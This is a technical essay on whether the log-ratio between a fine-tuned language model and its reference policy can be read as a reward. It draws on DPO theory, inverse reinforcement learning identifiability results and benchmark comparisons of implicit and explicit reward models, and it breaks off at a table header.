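The right-hand side is KL-penalised reinforcement learning with β = 1 and the log-ratio of teacher to reference as the reward. The left-hand side does not contain π_ref, so the reference on the right cancels whichever model we choose for it.

Suppose a student imitates the trained policy from the example. Depending on the reference, the student is maximising a reward that favours C, favours A, or is equal for A and B. Its updates and final probabilities are the same in each case. Whether it learned to value C more than A therefore depends on the choice of reference, which the training does not determine.

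Yang and colleagues point out that the teacher need not be produced by reinforcement learning on the reference, and that the two models can differ in size. They still regard the log-ratio as a meaningful training signal because it captures the shift in log-probability from the reference to the teacher. A sceptic who thinks the log-ratio only records a change between two policies would agree with that description.

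The cancellation depends on giving the reward and the penalty equal weight. If the reward has weight λ instead, the optimum satisfies

log π = λ log π_T + (1 − λ) log π_ref − log Z

as Yang and colleagues show for whole responses and *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) for single tokens. With λ = 2 the student overshoots the teacher, moving twice as far from the reference in log-probability, and the starting point of that movement now matters. From the original reference, the student gives C a probability of 0.78. From the reversed one, it gives A 0.61 and C only 0.18. The choice of reference then has practical consequences, which is why Yang and colleagues tested more than one. Doubling a displacement still requires no more than a displacement, so the sceptic can accept these results too.

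### The level of the log-ratio

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the log-ratio, averaged over responses from the reference, equals −β KL(π_ref‖π), so this average is never positive. Averaged over responses from the trained policy, the log-ratio equals +β KL(π‖π_ref), which is never negative. In the example, the two averages are −0.28 and 0.35. If the two policies swap roles, every log-ratio changes sign, but the average over responses from the new reference is still negative, at −0.35. For any two models that differ, the sign of the average therefore depends only on whether the reference or the trained policy generated the responses.

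A true reward has no such restriction. The equivalent rewards of 9.31, 10 and 11.39 average 9.72 under the reference. This exceeds the average log-ratio by β log Z(x), which Zhang writes as the average reward under the reference plus β KL(π_ref‖π*), here 9.72 + 0.28 = 10.

The negative average under the reference also explains why the "reward" of preferred answers falls during DPO when developers have first trained the reference on those answers. Rafailov and colleagues checked this by leaving out that first stage. Without it, the average log-ratio on their summarisation data showed little trend, and the log-ratio of preferred answers stayed above zero. In a robot bin-picking task using a related method, contrastive preference learning, the values rose without the first stage. The average can therefore fall, stay flat or rise during successful training, depending on how the developer prepared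 the reference. The fall still affects the model, because the probability lost by the preferred answers must go to responses outside the data, which Rafailov and colleagues warn could cause overfitting.

*Distill What You Trust* (2026) removes the arbitrary level by subtracting the average over the vocabulary from each token's log-ratio. If the teacher is optimal for some reward, the value of the state cancels, and the result depends only on the tokens' relative values. The correction also indicates that the objection applies to the level and not to the differences between responses, which are all that defenders of the reward view claimed to recover.

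### The log-ratio as evidence

Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account offers the sceptic an alternative to interpreting the log-ratio as a reward. By Bayes' rule, the log posterior minus the log prior equals the log-likelihood of the evidence minus a constant. If the reference policy is the prior and the trained policy is the posterior, the log-ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours a response.

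Filtering is the simplest case. Suppose a developer discards every text that contains a curse, which removes 10% of the reference policy's outputs. Each remaining text becomes more probable by a factor of 1/0.9, so its log-ratio is 0.11, whether it is a sonnet or a shopping list. A filter that removed more would give the remaining texts a higher log-ratio without making them any better.

Korbak and colleagues defend this account with what they call a double dissociation. Reward maximisation without a divergence term makes a language model collapse onto a few outputs. Generative Distributional Control, a fine-tuning method that minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, is not equivalent to reinforcement learning but achieves comparable results. They conclude that minimising a divergence explains the success of the KL-penalised method and that calling it reinforcement learning is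 "just a redescription". This argument is about which framework explains the training, and it can't show that there was no reward to recover, because their target distribution still contains a reward r learned from people. They also concede that the Bayesian account does not yet explain why the expected reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in published training runs.

The mathematical equivalence is not in dispute. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through, and notes that it was already known in work that treats control as inference. There is less agreement about what one has to assume to take the Bayesian language literally.

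*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) assumes rather little. It describes the log-ratio in terms of the information that turns the reference into the trained policy, and represents that information as an event X, which can be pictured as a test that each text passes with some probability. That probability may depend on the text but not on the model that wrote it. In the example, if A passes 10% of the time, B 20% and C 80%, then sampling from the reference and keeping only the responses that pass gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, exactly those of the trained policy.

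They prove that such an event exists for any two policies that give every text a positive probability. It is enough to make the chance of passing the test proportional to π/π_ref. The information reading therefore fits every pair of such models, just as the reward reading does. If fitting every pair shows that "reward" means little, it shows the same about "information".

*Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) sets a stricter condition for the update to be literally Bayesian. There must be a single joint distribution over responses and signals in which the reference is the distribution of responses before the signal and the trained policy is the distribution after it. The log-ratio is then the pointwise mutual information between response and signal, which is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the two occur together to how often they would if they were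 independent.

This requirement can fail. The rules of probability require the updated policies, averaged over every signal that might have arrived, to equal the reference. The test in the example satisfies this. A response sampled from the reference fails the test 80% of the time, and the failures are distributed as 0.675, 0.300 and 0.025. Weighting the passes by 0.2 and the failures by 0.8 returns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. But if a developer wants a politer model and would get one from any set of comparisons the labellers could plausibly return, every possible signal moves the policy in the same direction. The average then cannot equal the reference, so no joint distribution exists. Much fine-tuning is probably like this. Ortega therefore presents treating the updated policy as a posterior as an additional modelling assumption, and shows that even where it holds, the update determines only relative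 incentives within a context, not absolute rewards.

### Policies that have not reached the optimum

Every link between the log-ratio and the reward used in training assumes that the trained policy is optimal. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) equates the log-ratio with the scaled advantage minus a constant only for an ideal teacher, one that exactly solves the KL-penalised problem from the base model. A student that imitates such a teacher initially moves in the same direction as it would under reinforcement learning.

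Real runs often stop before they reach the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts Korbak and colleagues' reading and says that training approaches Bayesian inference as it converges. It adds that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with halting once the policy has moved a certain distance. A policy halted in this way is still optimal for its own log-ratio, but not for the reward on which the developer trained it. Yamashita and colleagues likewise note that the log-ratio in their own method changes with every update, and that the identity does not imply that training maximises any fixed score. By Zhang's algebra, the log-ratio for each response differs from the training reward (apart from the constant) by β log(π/π*), where π* is the optimum the run did not reach.

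The error can also change the relative sizes of the reward differences, rather than shrinking them all equally. Suppose the policy in the example has one adjustable number for each response and gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its number. On the first small gradient step, the penalty has no effect yet, and each number changes in proportion to the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. C's true reward is 1.39 above B's, and B's is 0.69 above A's, so C's lead over B is twice B's lead over A. In the log-ratio after that step, B's lead over A is four times C's lead over B. This happens because A is common under the reference, so its low reward has a large effect early on, while C is rare and has barely begun to rise. An observer who took this log-ratio for the reward would conclude that the main goal was to avoid A.

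The sceptic must still concede that if a developer trained with a KL penalty against a known reference, and the run converged, then the log-ratio equals the reward used, up to a constant for each prompt. The reference is then a fact about the training, and using a different one would misrepresent what happened.

### The reference as part of the objective

Even in that favourable case, the reward alone does not describe what the final policy maximises. The KL penalty splits into two parts, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves in a short lemma:

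−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + E_{y∼π}[ log π_ref(y|x) ]

Here H(π) is the entropy, the average of −log π(y|x), which grows as the policy spreads its probability more evenly. The trained policy therefore maximises the average of r + β log π_ref, plus β times the entropy, so a response is rewarded for being likely under the reference, separately from r.

In the usual training set-up that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the reward for each token is β times its log-probability under the reference, and the last token also receives the learned reward. With β = 0.1, a response that is 22,000 times less likely than another under the reference needs an extra reward of 1 to be equally likely after training. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the general point that the reward, the reference, and the type and strength of the penalty jointly define the target of training.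 If two correct solutions receive the same reward and the reference produces one a hundred times as often as the other, the optimal policy does too.

In the example, r + log π_ref is −1.20 for A, −1.20 for B and −0.92 for C. A and B tie, and the policy is equally likely to produce either. Predicting what the policy will do requires this sum, because the log-ratio alone leaves out the reference's contribution, which may matter more for prediction than the log-ratio does.

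The sceptic's own argument rules out calling r + β log π_ref the real reward, because behaviour supports that reading no more than the others. Entropy is a constant minus the KL divergence from a uniform policy, so an entropy-seeking maximiser is a KL-penalised one whose reference is uniform. The exchange identity gives this sum when π′ is uniform, and the result matches the middle column of the earlier table up to a constant.

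### Where comparisons settle the matter

Defenders of the reward view can reply that this argument concerns behaviour, while DPO starts from judgments. The exchange identity keeps the policy fixed by changing the reward, and the changed reward predicts different choices. The original rewards predict that people will prefer C to A eight times in nine, but the rewards read against the reversed reference predict that they will prefer A to C nine times in eleven, and a handful of labellers could show which prediction is right.

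The reply succeeds for the rewards that DPO fits, but it also changes what optimality means for them. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as adjusting a reward from which the policy follows automatically, rather than training a policy to maximise a reward. An incomplete run therefore leaves a poor fit to the comparisons, which a developer can measure. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer can't tell from the policy alone how far it is from the optimum.

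Won and colleagues also asked what real comparisons describe. They trained models on instruction-following data with two scores, the usual β log(π/π_ref) and a plain β log π, and the log-ratio produced better-aligned models. They take this to mean that labellers' choices encode the change the reference needs and do not directly describe the finished policy. Both sides of the debate can use the result, since it makes the labellers' reward and the change between the policies the same quantity. The evidence about labellers is indirect, though, because training with β log π also discards what the reference contributes to fluency, and that alone could make the resulting models worse.

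The two views do not disagree about any equation. They part over log-ratios that no judgments constrain, and those can turn up even in a model trained by DPO. Log-ratios add along a chain of checkpoints:

log( π_DPO / π_base ) = log( π_DPO / π_examples ) + log( π_examples / π_base )

where π_examples is the model after training on example answers and before DPO. The first term on the right has comparisons behind it, because π_examples was the reference in the DPO loss. The second term has none. Someone who measures the finished model against the original base model gets the sum of the two, and the comparisons can vouch for only one part of it. A defender of the reward view who wants to call the whole sum a reward needs a separate reason to believe that the model's training on examples was the pursuit of one.

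## The view that behaviour fixes a class of rewards and never one reward

Unlike the sceptic, researchers who study identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning assume that the agent pursues a reward. They also assume that its policy is optimal and that an observer knows this policy perfectly, and they ask which rewards would have produced it. The answer is always a set of rewards, and on their view the behaviour means the whole set. The log-ratio is one member, convenient because it is easy to compute. The remaining work is to find observations or assumptions that make the set smaller.

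In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether one can infer the cost an optimal controller minimises from its actions. If an agent only maximises reward, its actions tell us very little about that reward. A constant reward, for example, makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. We can infer much more if the agent has an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, because it then takes every available action sometimes, and how often depends on how good the action is.

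### The theorem

Cao and colleagues consider an agent that acts forever, discounts later rewards by a factor γ below 1 per step, and receives an entropy bonus with weight β. The transition law p(s′|s,a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward makes π optimal and v the optimal value:

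r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Since v is arbitrary, the policy reveals nothing about the values of the states.

The proof starts from the optimal policy, for which β log π(a|s) equals r(s,a) plus the discounted value of the next state minus v(s). Solving for r gives the formula, so no other reward can go with this π and v. One still has to check that v really is the optimal value for that reward. Call the true optimal value V and the scaled error g = (V − v)/β. Substituting r into the equation for V leaves

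exp(g(s)) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp( γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) g(s′) )

The right-hand side is an average, so it cannot exceed exp(γ max g). The largest value of g is therefore at most γ times itself, and because γ is below 1, it cannot be positive. By the same reasoning, the smallest value of g cannot be negative. So g is zero everywhere and V equals v.

The KL version follows quickly, because an agent with reward r and reference π_ref behaves like an entropy-seeking agent with reward r + β log π_ref. Applying the theorem to that sum and moving β log π_ref to the other side gives

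r(s,a) = β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) state the theorem in this form in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. The terms in v are potential shaping with −v as the potential, so the class contains the log-ratio and every reward that shaping can turn it into. If v is the agent's actual value function, the formula returns its actual reward. If v is zero, the formula returns the log-ratio, which is the reward of an agent that receives the full worth of each action immediately and expects no value afterwards. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods for inferring rewards tacitly set v to zero by assuming that an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward.

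Economists had identified the same class of rewards earlier. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces it to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar on models in which people maximise a payoff plus a random shock that only they can see. With the usual distribution of shocks, these people choose with the same probabilities as an entropy-seeking agent, so a researcher cannot tell from the choices alone whether their variability comes from hidden shocks or from a taste for variety.

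### Counting the unknowns

With 10 states and 5 actions, a reward consists of 50 numbers. The policy gives 40 independent probabilities, four per state, because the five probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves 10 numbers free, one per state. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the policy would fix all but one of the 50,257 rewards at each point in a text. The remaining one matters despite being a small share, because it sets how rewards in one state compare with rewards in another.

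This count assumes that the observer knows the reference. If not, the reference adds 40 unknowns, so there are 90 unknowns and only 40 equations. That leaves 50 undetermined, as many as the reward has, and by the exchange identity the reward could take any values. If β is also unknown, the reward's scale is unknown as well.

Changing the free numbers can change what an agent appears to value, as a small example shows. An agent lives in a box with two rooms and two buttons. The left button takes it to the left room and the right button takes it to the right room, wherever it starts. Let β be 1 and γ be 0.5, and suppose the agent presses the right button 62% of the time in both rooms. If the reference presses both buttons equally often, one explanation is that the agent earns 1 for every step it begins in the right room. Another is that it earns 0.5 for every press of the right button and does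 not care which room it is in. These rewards differ by shaping, with a potential of 1 in the right room and 0 in the left. If the reference is also uncertain, a third explanation is that the agent has no reward, only a habit of pressing the right button 62% of the time.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theorem to continuous states and actions and to tasks of fixed length. They show that two rewards lead to the same distribution of behaviour exactly when they differ only by shaping and by changes confined to a set of states and actions that the optimal policy visits with probability zero. All entropy-seeking optimal policies in a given environment leave the same set unvisited, so a different reward would not have made the agent go there. Under a KL penalty, this set is whatever the reference policy never reaches, and the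 behaviour is compatible with any finite reward there.

### Passive dynamics and rewards on states

An earlier form of the log-ratio comes from control problems that Emanuel Todorov studied in the 2000s. There the reference is the passive dynamics p₀(s′|s), the way a system moves if nobody controls it, such as the free swing of a pendulum. The agent chooses the distribution of the next state directly, receives a reward q(s) that depends only on the current state, and pays β times the KL divergence from the passive dynamics. The optimal controlled dynamics u satisfy

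β log( u(s′|s) / p₀(s′|s) ) = q(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

Only γV(s′) varies with the next state, so comparing the log-ratios of two states that can both follow s gives the difference in their values. Behaviour does not determine this difference when rewards can depend on actions. Once such comparisons link all the states, they determine q up to a constant. Dvijotham and Todorov built an inverse method on these problems in 2010. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) describes later work by Uchibe that estimates the log-ratio by logistic regression. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's transitions from passive ones, and its log-odds approximate the log-ratio.

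The reference is less arbitrary than usual in this setting, because an experimenter can measure how a pendulum swings on its own. The agent's penalty for departing from the free swing, and the rate of that penalty, are still assumptions.

Cao and colleagues give the exact condition under which behaviour fixes a state-only reward up to a constant, in environments where the outcome of each action is certain or the actions are sufficiently varied. Two states are linked if both can follow the same state, and the condition is that chains of links connect all states. They also show that sometimes no state-only reward explains the behaviour. For each pair of actions in a state, β times the difference in log π must equal γ times the difference in the expected value of the next state. These equations usually outnumber the unknown values, so they may have no solution. In the box they have one, which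 gives the reward of 1 for being in the right room.

The same restriction achieves nothing for a language model. Each text can be formed by adding one token to exactly one shorter text, so a reward on texts can encode any reward on tokens. It also follows that two texts are linked only if they are identical except for their last token.

Economists usually fix the free numbers differently, by treating the reward of one action in each state as known. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacement, whose cost the researcher specifies in advance. Kang calls this "a normalization, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. In the box, setting the reward of the left button to zero selects a reward of 0.5 for pressing the right one. The state restriction selected a different member of the same class, so the observer's explanation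 of the behaviour can depend on the convention used. Belomestny and colleagues also select one member, by least squares, and say that this does not remove the ambiguity.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn how to separate the reward from the shaping. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from a learner's, with a score that consists of a reward part and a shaping part. Kang shows that even a perfect result recovers only log π, the expert's advantage. Turning this into a reward requires that the reward depend only on the state, that transitions be deterministic, that the states be well connected and visited by the expert, and that training reach its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the reward is ambiguous again.

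### A second environment or discount factor

The three explanations of the box agree about everything the agent does there. They disagree once something about the box changes.

| Share of presses on the right button | Reward for being in the right room | Reward for pressing the right button | Habit, no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original box, γ = 0.5 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| More patient agent, γ = 0.9 | 71% | 62% | 62% |
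| Wires crossed, γ = 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 62% |

A patient agent that likes the right room cares more about where it will be next. If the wires are crossed so that each button leads to the other room, the agent switches to the left button. Either observation is enough to distinguish the first explanation from the second.

The general condition compares two environments with the same states and actions, the first with γ and p, the second with γ̃ and p̃. Consider two functions w and w̃ on the states that satisfy, for every state and action,

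w(s) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_s′ p̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′)

The left-hand side is a change in reward that does not affect behaviour in the first environment, and the right-hand side is one that does not affect behaviour in the second. A solution is therefore a change that does not affect behaviour in either. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if w or w̃ is constant in every solution. Then either no single reward is consistent with both policies, or the two policies together fix the reward up to a constant.

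For the box, let d be the difference in w between the rooms, and d̃ the difference in w̃. Comparing the rooms gives d = d̃. If only the discount factor changes, comparing the buttons gives γd = γ̃d̃, so d is zero. If the wires are crossed, comparing the buttons gives d = −d̃, so d is again zero. The condition would fail if the buttons had no effect in either environment, because liking one room could then never influence a choice.

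Cao and colleagues tested the theorem on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Given only the policy for γ = 0.95, their procedure repeatedly found wrong rewards that reproduced the policy almost exactly. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, it recovered the true reward, up to a constant and small numerical errors, from each of six random starting points. They gave the procedure exact policies and transition laws, and knew that both policies came from one reward. An observer of two real people would have to establish independently what their discount factors are and that they share a reward.

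A single agent with a deadline can provide similar information. On the last step it considers only the immediate and final rewards, but on earlier steps it also considers the rewards in between, so its policies at different steps resemble those of agents with different horizons. Cao and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour can fix a reward that stays the same over time, if the observer knows the final reward and the agent can reach the states in sufficiently varied ways.

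The narrowing also requires the reward to be a function of state and action only. If the reward can also depend on the next state, the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) adjusts automatically when the transition law changes, so changing the transition law cannot reveal it. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for the same reason, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

The last two columns of the table agree in every row, and they would agree in any other environment. Adamczyk and colleagues prove the exchange identity for tasks with many steps, and it holds for any transition law. An observer who doesn't know the reference can at best determine the sum r + β log π_ref. Observing more environments determines that sum more precisely, but cannot fully separate it into reward and habit if the reference stays the same in all of them.

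### Finite demonstrations and the angle between environments

Real observers have a limited number of demonstrations, and *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this undermines the guarantee. A recovered reward is transferable if a policy trained on it in a new environment scores almost as well under the expert's true reward as the best policy there. If the observer knows two experts' policies exactly, a value-distinguishing pair of environments is enough for the recovered reward to be transferable.

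Their counterexample has two states, 0 and 1, two actions, and a true reward of 1 for being in state 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the expert does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount δ. Knowing both experts' policies exactly would reveal the true reward for any positive δ. Yet the opposite reward, −1 for being in state 1, fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. With δ = 0.01, the second expert takes the special action in state 0 about 49.8% of the time under the true reward, and would take it 50.2% of the time under the opposite one. It would take roughly 50,000 observed choices in that state to separate the two predictions by two standard errors.

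The mistake leads to worse behaviour in a third environment, where an agent in state 1 can choose to stay there. An agent with the true reward stays 66% of the time, while one trained on the recovered reward stays 36%.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explain the failure geometrically. Treat each reward as a point in a space with one dimension per state and action. The rewards that fit one expert form a flat surface through the true reward, which extends in the directions of that environment's shaping terms. With exact knowledge, the surfaces of two experts share only the true reward and its constant shifts. Finite data thicken each surface into a slab, and two slabs that are nearly parallel overlap over a long distance. What matters is therefore the angle between the surfaces. One of the principal angles, which generalise the angle between two planes, is always zero because constant shifts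 belong to both surfaces. The second principal angle, θ, decides how well the reward transfers:

loss in any new environment ≤ ε̂ / ( c sin²(θ/2) )

where ε̂ is how far the experts fall short of optimal under the recovered reward, and c depends on the problem. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

Crossing the wires in the box gives an angle of 53°. The theorem varies only the transition law, but one can compute the same angle for a change of discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9, which gives 15°. The factor sin²(θ/2) is 0.20 for the crossed wires and 0.018 for the discount change. Both changes identify the reward in principle, but crossing the wires would do so from much less data.

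Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour checked the prediction in a small grid world with two experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. They varied the wind strength and used between a thousand and a million demonstrations per expert. Stronger winds made the two environments more different and increased the angle. The recovered reward was then closer to the true one and transferred better, both to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged controls.

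The guarantee is very loose. For an entropy-seeking agent with rewards between −1 and 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, one factor in the bound is e^20, or about 485 million. The bound covers the worst case, and the grid world results suggest that typical cases are much better. It also grows as the expert becomes more deterministic, because an expert that rarely takes worse actions provides little evidence of how bad they are.

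### A second reference policy

Training from a second reference, with the same reward and in the same environment, does not narrow the class either. The shaping terms depend on the transition law and the discount factor, but not on π_ref or β. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any reference, so the second reference cannot distinguish two rewards that differ by shaping. The two classes an observer derives are either identical or have no member in common.

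The second reference provides a test instead. If one reward explains both policies, the difference between their log-ratios must be a shaping term. Suppose training from a reference that gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 produces a policy with 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Training on the same reward from a uniform reference should then produce 0.09, 0.18 and 0.73. If the second policy were also 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, no single reward could explain both. The failure would not show which assumption was wrong. The reward might have changed, one of the runs might have stopped early, or training might have used a different reference from the one supposed.

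The counts below assume 10 states, 5 actions and a known β. A check is a number the observer could have predicted from the others.

| What the observer has | Numbers observed | Reward numbers left free | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, known reference | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| One policy, unknown reference | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Two policies from two known references | 80 | 10 | 40 |
| Two policies from a value-distinguishing pair of environments, known reference | 80 | 1 | 31 |
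| The same two policies, unknown shared reference | 80 | 41 | 31 |

A single policy can't test the claim that the agent pursues a fixed reward, because every policy that gives all actions a positive probability is optimal for some class of rewards. The sceptic made this complaint about the log-ratio, and it applies equally to the class. A second policy could show the claim to be false. The last row shows what the observer can learn without a known reference. The observer can confirm that some fixed reward and reference explain the behaviour. The observer can also rule out some rewards, because the reference's probabilities must add up to one in every state, but 41 of the reward's 50 numbers stay free. In the box, crossing the wires lets the observer distinguish a habit from a liking for the right room, but not from a liking for the right button.

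### Whether a class is enough

Cao and colleagues themselves supply the main objection to stopping at the class. They cite the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that models fitted to past behaviour fail when a government changes its policy, because people adapt their decisions to the new rules. Predicting how they will adapt requires knowing the rewards they face. A class that contains both a liking for the right room and a liking for the right button supports opposite predictions when the wires are crossed. It also leaves open whether someone who wants to help the agent should move it to the right room or hand it a right button, so on this objection the class is not yet a value.

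The reply is that many uses stay within the environment where the observer learned the class. From a given start, shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the class ranks all policies there and gives the exact differences between their total rewards. It also predicts what the agent would do under another β or another known reference. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note in the 2026 paper that only the resulting distribution of behaviour matters for copying an expert in the same environment. Their 2024 paper adds a guarantee that a reward recovered from a single expert transfers approximately to environments with a sufficiently similar transition law.

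The reply is particularly strong for a language model that writes a complete response by itself. The transition law just appends a token to the text, and it is the same for every developer and task. Nothing corresponds to the crossed wires, and shaping cannot change which of two complete responses to a prompt has the higher total reward. The objection is stronger when the next state depends on something outside the model, such as a user's reply or a tool's output. A reward inferred from conversations with one group of users may partly reflect how those users tend to respond, and rewards in the same class can then favour different behaviour with another group.

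## How well the log-ratio judges responses it was not trained on

For complete responses to a single prompt, unlimited comparisons determine every difference in reward, whichever reference the developer chooses. Real datasets are much smaller, usually with one label per pair, and developers want scores for responses that nobody has compared. If the log-ratio is a reward in the full sense, it should, with any reasonable reference, rank new responses about as well as an explicit reward model fitted to the same data. The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, which is 50% for random guessing.

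### The log-ratio and the policy's own ranking

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) used DPO to train two seven-billion-parameter models, Tulu 2 and Mistral, on UltraFeedback, a set of instructions that each have one answer GPT-4 judged better and one it judged worse. The reference was the model that training started from. The results for Tulu 2 are below. The last column gives length-corrected results from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own.

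| β | Log-ratio accuracy | Policy accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 43.9% | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 77.3% | 46.2% | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 77.8% | 48.3% | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 76.6% | 53.6% | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 75.8% | 60.5% | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 75.0% | 68.0% | degenerate text |

At β = 0.1 the log-ratio ranks more than three quarters of the pairs correctly, while the policy's own probabilities do worse than guessing. The inverted formula explains the contrast. Rearranged, it reads

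log π(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

so the policy's ranking mixes the learned reward with the reference's ranking, and a large β gives the reference more influence. The 46.2% mostly reflects the starting model's 43.9%. As β falls by a factor of 20, the policy's accuracy rises by 22 points, but the log-ratio's accuracy changes by less than three. One would expect this if the comparisons determine the reward and β only determines how far the reward moves the policy.

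A policy can rank pairs well and still write badly. At β = 0.005, Tulu 2 ranked 68% of the pairs correctly but produced degenerate text. The pairs contain only ordinary answers, so ranking accuracy doesn't measure how much probability the policy gives to nonsense. Tulu 2 produced its best answers at β = 0.02 and Mistral at 0.01, both well below the 0.1 that earlier projects had used.

Other researchers have scored responses with and without the reference after training. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, did this for ten DPO models and found clear drops without it. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a reward model detects subtle errors when response style varies. It scored four versions of Tulu 2 13B, each trained with DPO on a different dataset. Their accuracy was 57.5 to 62.1% with the reference and 44.6 to 54.4% without it. *RM-Bench* takes this as evidence that the reference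 plays a critical role. A simpler explanation is that DPO fits the difference between two log-probabilities, so dropping one afterwards leaves a quantity that DPO did not fit. Testing whether the reference helps learning requires training without it.

### Training with another reference or none

Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral with plain β log π as the reward. In theory this is only a change of coordinates, because it gives the same differences between responses as a log-ratio with a uniform reference. In practice, the plain log-probability ranked 69.7% of held-out pairs correctly, against 75.1% for the log-ratio. The gap is suggestive, but it comes from one model, and Liu and colleagues chose β for text quality rather than ranking accuracy.

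One likely reason for the gap is where training starts. When the reference is a copy of the initial network, every log-ratio starts at zero, so all differences between responses come from training on the comparisons. A plain log-probability starts with the network's existing ranking, which was right for only 43.5% of pairs and depends heavily on length. Training has to undo this ranking first, and 64,000 pairs may be too few to remove its effect, though unlimited data would.

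The model trained without a reference also wrote answers about twice as long as the model trained with one, and it scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 (12.84 against 16.25). *SimPO* (2024) addresses length directly by using the average log-probability per token as the reward. Another criticism of DPO in the paper is that it trains a log-ratio but generates text from the policy alone. In a later comparison on Llama 3 8B in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), SimPO scored 25.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 25.1. A model can therefore learn to write well without a reference if something else controls length.

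A stronger reference sometimes helped. Mistral's best score rose from 16.25 to 20.25 with a better instruction-tuned Mistral model as the reference, but was only 15.37 with Llama 3 70B. Tulu 2, which is built on Llama 2, improved from 10.46 to 11.17 with Llama 3 70B, but never exceeded its pre-DPO score with the Mistral reference. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reference must be compatible with the model being trained, probably through a shared architecture or similar pre-training data.

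These results show that real training runs fall well short of the theoretical optimum. An optimal policy earns at least the reference's average reward, because it could always match the reference. Llama 3 70B scores 34.40 on AlpacaEval 2, about three times the score of the Tulu 2 model that used it as a reference. The benchmark does not measure the learned reward exactly, but the shortfall is large. The DPO loss includes the reference's probabilities only for responses in the training pairs, so nothing draws the network towards the reference on other text. The experiments do not show whether the log-ratio became better or worse at judging responses, because the scores measure only the text that the policies wrote.

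### Comparisons with explicit reward models

Two controlled comparisons from 2024 favoured explicit reward models over the log-ratio. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* trained both kinds of reward on the same Reddit summaries in the same order. The log-ratio had lower validation accuracy across three model sizes and four random seeds.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the log-ratio with an explicit reward model on familiar and unfamiliar data. They trained both on one of three preference datasets, starting from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or Mistral 7B, and tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit model won 52% of the comparisons on the same dataset, nearly a tie, and over 90% on the others. They report that the log-ratio's accuracy fell by 3% on average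 and 7% at most. It also did worse when they changed only the prompts or only the model that wrote the responses.

The difference affects models trained with these scores. In iterative DPO, a model writes new responses, a reward ranks them, and DPO trains the model on the ranked pairs. Lin and colleagues started from a Gemma 2B model that scored 10.09 on AlpacaEval after ordinary DPO. Two further rounds raised the score to 13.86 when the explicit reward ranked the responses and to 11.13 when the log-ratio ranked them.

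*RM-Bench*, by contrast, found that the log-ratio beat the explicit model on all four datasets, by 2.0 to 5.3 points, when both were trained on the same preference data. In 2025, Razin and colleagues offered a way to reconcile these results. They trained both kinds of reward from six language models of one to eight billion parameters and distinguished changes of wording from changes of subject.

| Training data | Test | Explicit model | Log-ratio |
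|---|---|---|---|
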